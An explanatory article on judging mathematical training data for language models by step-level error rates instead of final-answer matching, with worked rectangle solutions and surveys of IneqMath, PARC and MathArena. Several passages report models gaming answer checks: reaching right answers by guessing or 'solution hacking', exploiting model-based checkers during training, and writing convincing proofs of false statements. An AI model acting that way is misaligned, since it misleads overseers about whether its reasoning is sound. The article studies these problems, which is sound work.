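# Measuring the quality of mathematical supervision by step-level errors instead of answer matching

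## Supervision, answer matching and step-wise error rates: the basic terms

Language models learn mathematics largely from worked solutions, each consisting of a problem, some lines of reasoning, and a final answer. Supervision means this teaching material and the verdicts that go with it. Developers gather tens of thousands of solutions, too many to read carefully, so they usually grade each one by answer matching, which tests whether its final answer agrees with a reference answer. A short program can run this test with very little computation, but it doesn't check the reasoning that leads to the answer.

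The step-wise error rate is the share of a solution's steps that are wrong in themselves, averaged over the solutions. It measures the same material in more detail than answer matching does, and was proposed as a better guide to what a model will learn.

### Two ways of training on mathematics

A supervision set consists of the problems and written solutions on which a model trains. The person or model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. In much current work the teacher is simply the bigger model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: developers collect solutions in advance from a strong model, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and train a smaller one on them, with around 32 billion parameters in that paper's case. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a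 model.)

The training method is supervised fine-tuning. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and formulas, and at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning goes through the teacher's solution token by token, reads off the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student's parameters to raise it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, define the quantity to minimise, the loss, as an average over the supervision set. In simplified notation, a solution of T tokens contributes

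$$\text{loss} = -\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\right)$$

where p_t is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's t-th token, given the problem and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the pressure to change is greatest where the student found the teacher's text unlikely.

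In training for reasoning, the target is the whole chain of reasoning followed by the answer, and the sum runs over both. The answer may take up three tokens out of several hundred, so answer matching checks only a small part of what the student is learning to reproduce. No term in the formula depends on whether the text is true, so the student is trained to imitate false lines in the teacher's solution just as it is trained to imitate correct ones.

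The formula doesn't measure how much harm a false line does. Yu and colleagues report that some researchers think fine-tuning extends the range of problems a student can solve, while others think it mostly teaches the outward form of a solution. If the second group is right, errors in the content of the steps might not matter much.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers needs no teacher's solution at all. The student writes its own attempts at a problem whose answer is known, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this, while noting that earlier work had already used the idea for mathematics. Their reward for an attempt y at problem x is

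$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with α fixed at 10. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the program takes the last number in the attempt and compares it with the label. The full training objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the student drifts away from the model it started as. Nothing that the student writes between the problem and that last number enters v.

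*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) says that fine-tuning ties the student to one given path, while reinforcement learning lets it explore several and strengthens those that end in a correct answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They tied the reward for reasoning to the final answer and put no constraint on the reasoning itself beyond a required layout. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), recent studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also reward final answers almost exclusively.

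Developers often combine the two methods. Yu and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as a common practice, and DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, went through stages of both. Guo and colleagues then transferred its abilities to several smaller models. A model that learned to reason largely from rewards for right answers can therefore be used to train other models, which copy its steps as well as its answers.

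Reinforcement learning uses answer matching as the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning uses it before training, either to filter the teacher's solutions or to measure the quality of a supervision set. The step-wise error rate was originally an alternative way to measure that quality.

### One slip and a wrong method

The outcome error rate is the share of solutions in a set whose final answer is wrong. For N solutions, let o_i be 1 if the final answer of solution i fails to match the key and 0 if it matches. Then

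$$\text{outcome error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

Some of these failures may be correct answers that the matching rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the comparison simple but brittle, because a model can solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a different format from the key, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Modern systems often add symbolic simplification to catch such cases.

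But suppose the matching works perfectly. An invented problem shows what the rate still leaves out. A rectangle has a perimeter of 36 cm, and its length is 3 cm more than twice its width. What is its area? The width is 5 cm and the length 13 cm, so the key reads 65 square centimetres. Solution A goes like this:

1. Call the width w. The length is then 2w + 3.
2. The perimeter is 36, so 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36.
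3. Dividing by 2 gives 3w + 3 = 18.
4. Subtracting 3 gives 3w = 12, so w = 4.
5. The length is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.
6. The area is 4 × 11 = 44.

Each line here is one step, a unit of the solution that makes a claim we can judge as true or false, valid or invalid. Line 4 contains an error, since 18 minus 3 is 15. The other five lines are sound. Lines 5 and 6 state false values, but they correctly calculate the length and area from a width of 4 cm. With a width of 5 cm, the same steps would give an area of 65 cm².

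Line 4 is a native error, meaning the step itself contains a miscalculation or bad inference, whether or not the earlier steps are correct. Lines 5 and 6 are inherited errors because they follow validly from their premises (the earlier steps and given facts they rely on), but one of those premises is wrong.

Solution B tackles the same problem:

1. A rectangle has four sides, so each side is 36 ÷ 4 = 9.
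2. The width is 3 more than twice this side, so the width is 2 × 9 + 3 = 21.
3. The length is the rest of the perimeter, 36 − 21 = 15.
4. The area of a rectangle is its length plus its width.
5. So the area is 15 + 21 = 36.
6. Areas come in square centimetres, so we square 36 and get 1,296.

Solution B has five native errors and one inherited error. A rectangle has four equal sides only if it is a square. The rule in the problem gives the length, but line 2 uses it for the width. The perimeter contains each side twice, the area is the product of the length and width, and squaring a number does not convert its units. Only line 5 is a valid inference, given lines 2 to 4, so its error is inherited.

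Answer matching counts A and B as one failure each, so a set containing only these two has an outcome error rate of 100%, and in reinforcement learning both attempts would earn a reward of zero. But a student that imitates solution A practices turning a word problem into an equation, along with one bad subtraction, while a student that imitates solution B practices five separate false statements.

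The step-wise error rate registers this difference. If solution i has n_i steps, of which w_i are native errors, then

$$\text{step-wise error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

Solution A scores 1/6, or about 17%, and solution B scores 5/6, or about 83%. The rate for the pair is the mean of the two, 50%. Dividing by n_i before averaging gives a six-step solution the same weight as a sixty-step one.

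The two rates are loosely linked. If the key is right and the matching works, a complete solution with a wrong final answer must contain at least one native error, because valid steps from true facts cannot lead to a false conclusion. Its ratio w_i/n_i is therefore between 1/n_i and 1, but the solution counts as 1 in the outcome error rate whatever the ratio. A solution with a right answer can still have a nonzero w_i.

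The finer measure also takes more work to obtain. A program can compute every o_i from the last line of each solution, but w_i requires a step judge, which is a person, model or formal checker that reads the solution and labels its steps.

### Where the measure comes from

He, Yin and Peng (2024) introduced the step-wise error rate in October 2024 in *Guiding Through Complexity*. They asked how weak teachers, meaning average human annotators and the AI systems of the day, can supervise a student on problems that the teachers themselves often get wrong. In the usual arrangement, the teacher is strong and its solutions are presumably good. He, Yin and Peng (2025) presented the paper, with a slightly shorter subtitle, at the NAACL conference on computational linguistics the following April.

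A weak teacher can write solutions to hard problems and get many of them wrong, or write solutions to easier subproblems and get most of them right. To compare these options, He and colleagues needed supervision sets of known quality, which they at first measured by the outcome error rate. They assembled about 42,000 hard problems, had GPT-4o-mini break each into two or three subproblems, and paired every problem and subproblem with a correct solution and an incorrect one. For a set with an outcome error rate of 20%, they used the incorrect solution for a fifth of the problems. They could set the rate from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

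The training runs on these sets led them to doubt that the outcome error rate reliably indicated quality. They argued that checking only whether the final answer is correct ignores severity, meaning how badly a solution fails. A wrong solution may be coherent apart from a small computational error, or its logic may be broken from the start. They proposed the step-wise error rate as an indicator of severity, and explicitly did not count a step as an error if it was logically correct and merely used a wrong value from an earlier mistake.

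An example from their appendix shows the same contrast as the rectangle, in solutions that real models produced. A triangle ABC has centroid G and sides a, b and c opposite the angles A, B and C. The vectors from G to A, B and C, multiplied by a/5, b/7 and c/8 respectively, add up to zero, and the task is to find angle B. The sides are in the ratio 5 : 7 : 8, which makes B equal to 60 degrees. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct found the ratio correctly but then put the wrong side into the law of cosines. Its remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake and give an angle of about 82 degrees. He and colleagues counted one wrong step in eleven, or 9.1%. Cohere's Command-R used vectors that it never defined, asserted that the sines of a triangle's three angles add up to 1, equated the sum of the sides with twice the area, and gave an angle of 12 degrees. Here they counted six wrong steps in nine,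 or 66.7%, whereas answer matching marks both solutions simply as wrong.

Earlier research had already distinguished outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two, the second using labels that stop at the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues also reported a trace error rate, the share of a model's right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. This rate treats a solution with one wrong step the same as a solution with ten. In the material a student trains on, He and colleagues instead counted the wrong steps within each solution.

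He et al. counted errors by hand. For each teacher model, they took 60 problems with incorrect solutions, calculated the fraction of steps that were erroneous in each solution, and averaged those fractions. This was feasible because the solutions were short: those to the hard problems averaged about 13 steps in a small sample. Solutions from current reasoning models can be so long that developers cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and counting their errors by hand would be much more work. He et al. define the error rate over a whole supervision set but measured it only on solutions with wrong answers, so their published figures give the average share of erroneous steps in those solutions alone. A set that also contains solutions with right answers would have its own rate, and computing it would require checking the steps in those solutions too.

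## What answer matching misses in right and wrong solutions

Answer matching became the standard check for good reasons. It is inexpensive and gives the same verdicts every time it runs. It also ignores prose, so a confident tone or a tidy layout doesn't raise the score. Language models that grade whole solutions are easier to sway. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on MathArena, a public platform that tests models on mathematics, lists a preference for their own work among the biases of such judges. MathArena keeps its final-answer competitions because automatic checking is scalable and reliable.

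Final answers also carry information about ability. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, includes 45 questions that ask for both a final answer and a proof. Scores on the final answers correlated at 0.51 with the marks that human graders gave for progress on the proofs. This moderate correlation is enough to roughly estimate a model's ability, but not to judge a single solution.

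### A right answer from two errors

Answer matching has two blind spots. It treats all wrong answers alike, as it did with solutions A and B to the rectangle problem, and it passes every right answer, whatever reasoning led there. A writer can reach a right answer by guessing, by testing a few special cases and assuming the rest, by asserting something true without proving it, or by making two errors that cancel. Solution C to the rectangle problem (a perimeter of 36 cm, and a length 3 cm more than twice the width) contains a pair of cancelling errors:

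1. Call the width w. The length is then 2w − 3.
2. The perimeter is 36, so 2(w + 2w − 3) = 36.
3. Dividing by 2 gives 3w − 3 = 18.
4. Moving the 3 to the other side gives 3w = 15, so w = 5.
5. The width and length add up to half the perimeter, 18, so the length is 18 − 5 = 13.
6. The area is 5 × 13 = 65.

Line 1 of solution C has a minus sign where the problem requires a plus, and lines 2 and 3 carry the mistake forward. Line 4 then subtracts 3 from 18 instead of adding it, which undoes the first error. Adding 3 would have given 3w = 21 and w = 7. Lines 5 and 6 are valid, and the final answer, 65, matches the key. Two of the six steps have native errors, so the error rate is 33%, twice that of solution A.

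A developer who trains only on solutions with right answers would keep C and throw away A. The student would then practise reading "more than" as a minus and moving a term across an equation without changing its sign. On a problem that needs only one of those operations, nothing would cancel the error.

### How many right answers rest on unsound reasoning

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark that measures how often models reach right answers without sound solutions. Medallists wrote its 200 test problems, which are new olympiad-level inequalities. Inequality problems normally require a proof, so Sheng and colleagues reworded them to have a final answer. Some require the solver to identify which relation holds between two expressions, and others to find the best possible constant, such as the largest C for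 which a + b ≥ C√(ab) whenever a and b are positive.

The answer to that example is 2. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, but proving that 2 works for every a and b takes a further argument, such as that (√a − √b)² is never negative. A model can stop after the trial and still give the right answer without a proof.

Sheng and colleagues graded the solutions of 29 models with five language-model judges. One compared the final answer with the answer key. The other four each checked for a single flaw: a general claim drawn from a few test cases, a logical gap, an approximation where the argument needs an exact value, or an arithmetic error. A solution counted towards overall accuracy only if it passed all five judges.

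On average, the models answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions passed every judge. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the highest answer accuracy, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge. OpenAI's o3 answered only 37.0% correctly, but 21.0% of its solutions passed every judge, the highest share of any model. Answer matching therefore ranked these two models in the wrong order if the aim was sound solutions. Logical gaps appeared in 85.0% of solutions, reliance on test cases in 59.7%, and arithmetic errors in only 6.8%.

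The judges were fairly reliable, with an average F1 score of 0.93 against human labels (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge raises false alarms or misses flaws), although the arithmetic judge scored only 0.80. A more serious concern is that the judges applied contest standards of rigour. A step that states something true without justifying it fails the logical-gap judge, but not everyone would call it a native error. The drop from 43.0% to 5.0% therefore shows how rarely the models wrote full proofs, not what share of their steps were wrong.

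Answer matching also marks unfinished solutions the same as confused ones. In IneqMath, Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens by default, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly under that limit. Its solutions almost never failed the arithmetic or approximation judges, though, and its overall accuracy improved when the limit rose, so many of its failures were probably unfinished solutions.

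Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built DeepSeek-R1, used human readers instead in *Right Is Not Enough*. They took 146 problems with final answers from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset. Two models trained with rewards for right answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Graduate students with contest experience then checked the reasoning, and different people reviewed each label in three rounds.

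The models reached the right answer on 117 of the problems, but the readers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers (49.6%). The reasoning was sound for 28 of the 52 right answers on the Chinese contest and 30 of the 52 on OpenMathReasoning, but for none of the 13 on the IMO problems. Among all flawed solutions in the dataset, the most common main faults were logical fallacies (59.8%) and guessing (34.1%).

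The OpenMathReasoning figure matters for training because developers use that dataset for supervised fine-tuning. *Right Is Not Enough* reports in a table that 57.7% of the right-answer solutions are sound. Its introduction instead states that 57.7% of the sampled solutions contain flaws, but the counts agree with the table. In this small sample, a filter that kept only right answers would have let through 22 unsound solutions out of 52.

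### Whether newer models do better

Both of those studies date from June 2025. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with eleven models, most of them newer, and 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", their term for reaching a right answer by numerical search, partial enumeration, guessing or a similar shortcut at the step the problem was meant to test. Solution hacking accounted for 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

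A panel of language models made these judgements. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, it found 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. This is probably right for models that often take shortcuts, but for models that rarely do, false alarms could outnumber missed shortcuts.

A solution can also take a shortcut without making a false step. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until a set gave the right product. They count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the final multiplication proves the answer correct, and the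 solution could have a step-wise error rate of zero.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used a standard much closer to the native error. They labelled a step wrong only if it made a false claim, and did not penalise plausible claims for lacking a proof. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error.

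The drop from half in 2025 to a sixth in 2026 is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the subjects, problems and standards all differ. Ren and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing successive model versions on the same problems. From GPT-5.1 to 5.4, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, each version was more accurate than the last and used fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus improved in the same way up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 used more shortcuts and scored lower.

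Proof contests also show that a good final-answer score does not guarantee good proofs, even for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems but 47.0% on the proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on the final-answer problems and 98.2% on the proofs, whereas the best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that year's contest. The comparison between final answers and proofs is rough, because the problems were different and the USAMO has only six.

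So the gap has probably narrowed for the best models, but it remains wide for weaker models and harder problems. In Ren and colleagues' data, shortcuts appeared in 0.5% of all solutions to easy mathematics problems, 38.3% at contest level and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested small models beyond their training range. Even though these models had trained only on valid solutions, 31.6% of their right answers on the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

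Ren and colleagues also tried telling the models to derive their answers properly or say that they couldn't. On a hard mathematics subset, the strictest instruction cut answer accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers that the models had reached by shortcuts and could not derive.

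### Mistakes in the matcher and in the key

Matchers can also misjudge the final answer itself, rejecting some right answers and accepting some wrong ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker tested on 500 problems wrongly accepted no answers but wrongly rejected 52, including 0.028672, which the key gave as 448/15625. A language model doing the same job wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including a response that left its answer boxes empty.

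The choice of matching program can matter more than many differences between models. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a test for matchers that rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form and counts any rejection as an error. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that the strictest rules failed on a box or a punctuation mark, while better ones failed on answers made up of several intervals or tuples. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, handled more forms but also gave credit for sets that were only partly right.

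*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more right answers as the models they grade get stronger. Model-based checkers are more accurate on fixed test data, but a model in training can learn to exploit them, so its reward rises without real improvement. The paper recommends rules wherever they work well and a mix of both types elsewhere. For numerical answers, either type may be enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker became important when the answers were harder to verify.

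*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, shows how they affect reinforcement learning. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of right responses that it rejects. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a right response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Training works on the difference between them:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

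J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 when the reward carries no information. Its value depends on what counts as right. *Checking the Checkers* points out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. In *Right Is Not Enough*, the readers judged 88 of the 146 solutions unsound, and 59 of those had right answers, so ρ⁺ is 67%. All 58 sound solutions had right answers, so ρ⁻ is zero and J is about 0.33. As a test of reasoning on these problems, answer matching gives about a third of the signal a perfect checker would.

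Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six benchmarks that its experts audited, including wrong reference solutions, and notes that models often solved a problem correctly when the reference solution was wrong. Both audits cover physics, and the rate of wrong keys in mathematics may differ. But in any subject, if a problem is well posed, every solution that matches a wrong key must contain at least one native error, so the filter discards the sound solutions and keeps only faulty ones.

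### Grading proofs, where there is no answer to match

A problem that begins "prove that" already contains the conclusion, so every attempt ends with the same last line. Comparing last lines is therefore useless, and a grader has to check the reasoning. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes three ways MathArena has done this.

For two undergraduate contests, the official juries graded the solutions. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer contest did not know that a model had written its entry, while the Putnam jury did. For a third contest, the IMC 2025, MathArena's own experts wrote a marking scheme for each problem and applied it by hand. For the USAMO 2026 the team used a jury of three language models and then reviewed every solution manually. The table gives the reviewed scores of three models, and how many percentage points higher or lower the automatic graders had put them:

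| Writer of the proofs | Score after human review | Jury of three models | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | −0.6 | 0 | +6.0 | +11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | −0.6 | 0 | +11.9 | +19.1 |

The jury came within 0.6 points of the final score each time, though this agreement may be slightly inflated because the reviewers checked existing grades. Single judges varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each overrated their own proofs by more than 11 points. Self-preference can't fully explain this, since Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 points. Both were lenient with weak proofs, and a lenient judge would undercount errors in the solutions that have the most.

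Another option is to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. This removes the judge's discretion, but writing such proofs is still hard for models. GPT-5.5 proved only 17.1% of MathArena's research-level statements in Lean.

MathArena also found a way to catch bad proofs without reading them. For its BrokenArXiv benchmark, it alters results from recent research papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. Any supposed proof of a false statement must contain a native error. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, avoided claiming a proof in only 37.7% of these cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in 71.7%. A model that proves true statements well may still write convincing but invalid proofs of false ones.

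### When to read the steps

Answer matching is enough to measure how often a model gets answers right, provided that someone has checked the key, the answers are short but hard to guess, and the problems are comfortably within the model's ability. On guessability, Ren and colleagues saw fewer shortcuts on a very hard physics benchmark whose answers are long formulas than on problems with integer answers. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, suggests that problem writers check whether a known error gives the right answer for the chosen numbers. A student who adds two sides of a square instead of multiplying them gets the correct area if the side is 2, but the wrong area if it is 3.

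If a student model will copy the solutions, someone should read a random sample step by step. This matters most when the problems are near the limit of the teacher's ability, when the answer is one of a few options, or when the set deliberately includes wrong answers. For proofs, someone should always check the reasoning. Solutions with right and wrong answers should be sampled separately, as should easy and hard problems, because error rates can differ greatly between these groups.

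A language model can do some of the reading, but it is more likely to overlook an error when the final answer is right. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of the human-labelled reasoning errors in solutions with wrong answers and 83% in those with right answers. Human reading is therefore most useful for solutions with right answers. He and colleagues read 60 wrong-answer solutions for each teacher. The same number of right-answer solutions is enough for a first check, because if 5% of the solutions in a large set were flawed, a random sample of 60 would include at least one flawed solution more than 95% of the time.

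## Separating steps that are wrong in themselves from steps that inherit a mistake

Solution A to the rectangle problem has one native error, the bad subtraction in line 4, and two inherited errors, in lines 5 and 6. Someone labelling the steps could count one error or three, so the solution's error rate could be 17% or 50%. Researchers use several rules for labelling the steps after a mistake, and these can give very different rates for the same text.

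### Labelling a solution in four stages

The labeller divides the solution into steps, lists the premises of each step, judges each step given its premises, and then traces wrong premises forward to find the steps that inherit a mistake.

Many developers divide solutions at blank lines. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that this breaks up connected reasoning and produces too many fragments in long solutions. They had a language model divide about 2,000 existing solutions into distinct units of reasoning, then trained another model to write its solutions in such units. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, also used a model to divide the text, but told it to copy every word exactly and required the joined steps to reproduce the original. This stops the model from correcting mistakes as it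 divides the text. The choice of boundaries affects the error rate because it determines the number of steps.

For the next stages, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give exact definitions. They turn a solution into a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC, in which every step has links to the earlier steps it relies on. The premises P_i of a step s_i are a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions, verifiability and minimality:

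$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1$$

$$F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s_j \text{ in } P_i$$

F is 1 if the listed steps are enough to check s_i, and 0 otherwise. Verifiability means that F is 1, and minimality means that removing any step from the list would make it 0. The instructions for labelling premises also include a step 0, which holds the problem statement and basic mathematical principles. Any step may rely on it.

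A step can be checkable and still be wrong. In solution A, a judge needs only line 3, 3w + 3 = 18, to check line 4, 3w = 12, and line 4 fails the check. Sometimes more than one set can meet the two conditions. If two earlier lines both state the width, a later line that uses the width needs only one of them, and the choice matters if only one is sound.

Mukherjee and colleagues then use a language model to check each step on its own for calculation errors. The model also checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, with unrelated parts of the solution hidden. They hide those parts because irrelevant text is known to distract language models, and doing so made the checks more accurate. A step that fails either check is a native error.

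The last stage needs no further judgement. A program goes through the steps that passed both checks and looks at their premises. If any premise is wrong, the step becomes an inherited error, which the paper calls an accumulation error. An inherited error counts as a wrong premise in its turn, so a mistake can pass down a long chain. A step that fails its own check remains a native error even if its premises are wrong too. For solution A, the result is:

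| Line | Claim | Premises | Does it follow? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length is 2w + 3 | Problem | Yes | Correct |
| 2 | 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36 | Problem, line 1 | Yes | Correct |
| 3 | 3w + 3 = 18 | Line 2 | Yes | Correct |
| 4 | 3w = 12, so w = 4 | Line 3 | No | Native error |
| 5 | The length is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 | Lines 1 and 4 | Yes | Inherited error |
| 6 | The area is 4 × 11 = 44 | Lines 4 and 5 | Yes | Inherited error |

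If line 5 had used a width of 6 instead of the 4 from line 4, it would be a native error, because misusing an earlier value is a logical inconsistency under Mukherjee and colleagues' labelling instructions.

The program traces errors using the labels rather than the truth of each line, so it can label a true line as an inherited error. In solution C, lines 2 and 3 inherit an error from line 1, and a second native error in line 4 cancels it. Lines 5 and 6 are valid and true, but the program labels them as inherited errors because they rely on line 4, which the judge has marked wrong. If inherited errors count, the error rate of solution C is 100%, although its answer matches the key. The native rate is 33% whether the labeller marks lines 5 and 6 as correct or as inherited errors.

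### All premises at once or pair by pair

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of prompting a language model to identify a step's premises, the earlier steps it relies on. In the aggregative method, the model receives the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises in one reply. In the dyadic method, the model checks one earlier step at a time and decides whether the later step relies on it. A solution of n steps takes at most n questions with the aggregative method and n(n − 1)/2 with the dyadic method. For eleven steps, that is 11 and 55 questions, respectively.

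They compared the replies with premises that OpenAI's o1-preview had identified. Precision is the share of listed premises that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine premises that the model lists. For GPT-4o on solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, the results were:

| Solutions | All at once: precision | All at once: recall | Pair by pair: precision | Pair by pair: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
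| Right answer | 89% | 94% | 75% | 99% |
| Wrong answer | 85% | 95% | 68% | 93% |
| Errors inserted on purpose | 83% | 95% | 67% | 79% |

Asking about each pair of lines separately found nearly every premise in the right-answer solutions, but it also added many false ones. Its advantage in finding premises didn't extend to the faulty solutions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the model tended to accept indirect links. In solution A, line 6 relies on line 4, which relies on line 3. A model given only lines 3 and 6 may label line 3 a premise of line 6, although line 6 doesn't use it directly.

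They consider recall more important than precision, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one only gives the judge more to read. This is mostly right for the tracing stage too. Adding an indirect premise rarely changes a label, since a mistake in line 3 would reach line 6 through line 4 anyway. Adding an unrelated premise is more harmful, because if that premise is wrong, the program will label a sound step as an inherited error.

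Asking for all premises at once is therefore more accurate and takes less computation. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall above 96% on all four datasets tested, which included competition problems. Its precision was between 70% and 81%, so 19% to 30% of the premises it listed were unnecessary. A person checking the resulting graph should look most closely at steps labeled as inherited errors because of a single doubtful link.

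### Rival rules for the steps after a mistake

He and colleagues do not count inherited errors, but their definition of an erroneous step includes steps that are irrelevant to earlier ones. A true statement could therefore be marked wrong because it has no bearing on the argument. This seems to matter little in practice. They marked 25 steps wrong in five solutions to a trigonometry problem, and every reason they gave concerns a false or unsupported claim.

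Mukherjee and colleagues label native and inherited errors separately, so a reader can calculate the error rate with or without the inherited ones. In PERL, their collection of 607 labelled solutions, o1-preview labelled 764 of the 3,639 steps as native errors and 741 as inherited, so including inherited errors would nearly double the number of wrong steps.

First-error labelling avoids this distinction by stopping at the earliest mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) use it for a model that checks solutions and returns the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if the whole solution is correct. They argue that later steps may be valid in isolation but are mathematically unsound because they rest on faulty premises. The rule also saves work, because a judge can stop reading at the first mistake and doesn't have to work out what would follow from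 a false claim.

Counting every step after the first mistake as wrong can overstate the error rate, because later steps don't always depend on that mistake. Another problem in He and colleagues' appendix asks for every possible value of a/|a| + b/|b| + c/|c| + d/|d| + abcd/|abcd|, where a, b, c and d are nonzero. Each fraction is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its numerator, so the problem can be solved case by case. The August 2024 version of Cohere's Command-R did this in 17 steps. In step 5, it added −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 and got 0 instead of 1, then moved on to cases that don't use that result. He and colleagues marked six of the 17 steps wrong, or 35.3%. Counting every step from step 5 onwards as wrong gives 13 of 17, or 76.5%, even though six of those 13 steps are true and rely on nothing false.

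Zhao and colleagues count most inherited errors as wrong, but not all. They mark a later step wrong if it introduces a new error, uses an earlier error as a fact to advance the argument, or reinforces a wrong line of reasoning. They mark a step correct if it only restates where the argument stands. For example, if a model's reasoning includes a dog bark that isn't in the recording, a later step that chooses an answer because of the bark is wrong and gets the same error type as the original claim.

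The prompt for the two language models that labelled their data adds the condition that a false claim counts as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. He and colleagues' definition does not include it. This condition is reasonable for judging whether an argument supports its answer, but less suitable for training data, because the student also learns to reproduce false remarks that the rest of the solution doesn't use.

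For measuring the teacher's mistakes, the native count has the advantage of not depending on where they fall. If the slip in solution A had come in line 2, four later lines would have inherited it, and if it had come in line 6, none would have. With inherited errors included, one slip could give an error rate from 17% to 83%, while the native rate is 17% wherever the slip occurs.

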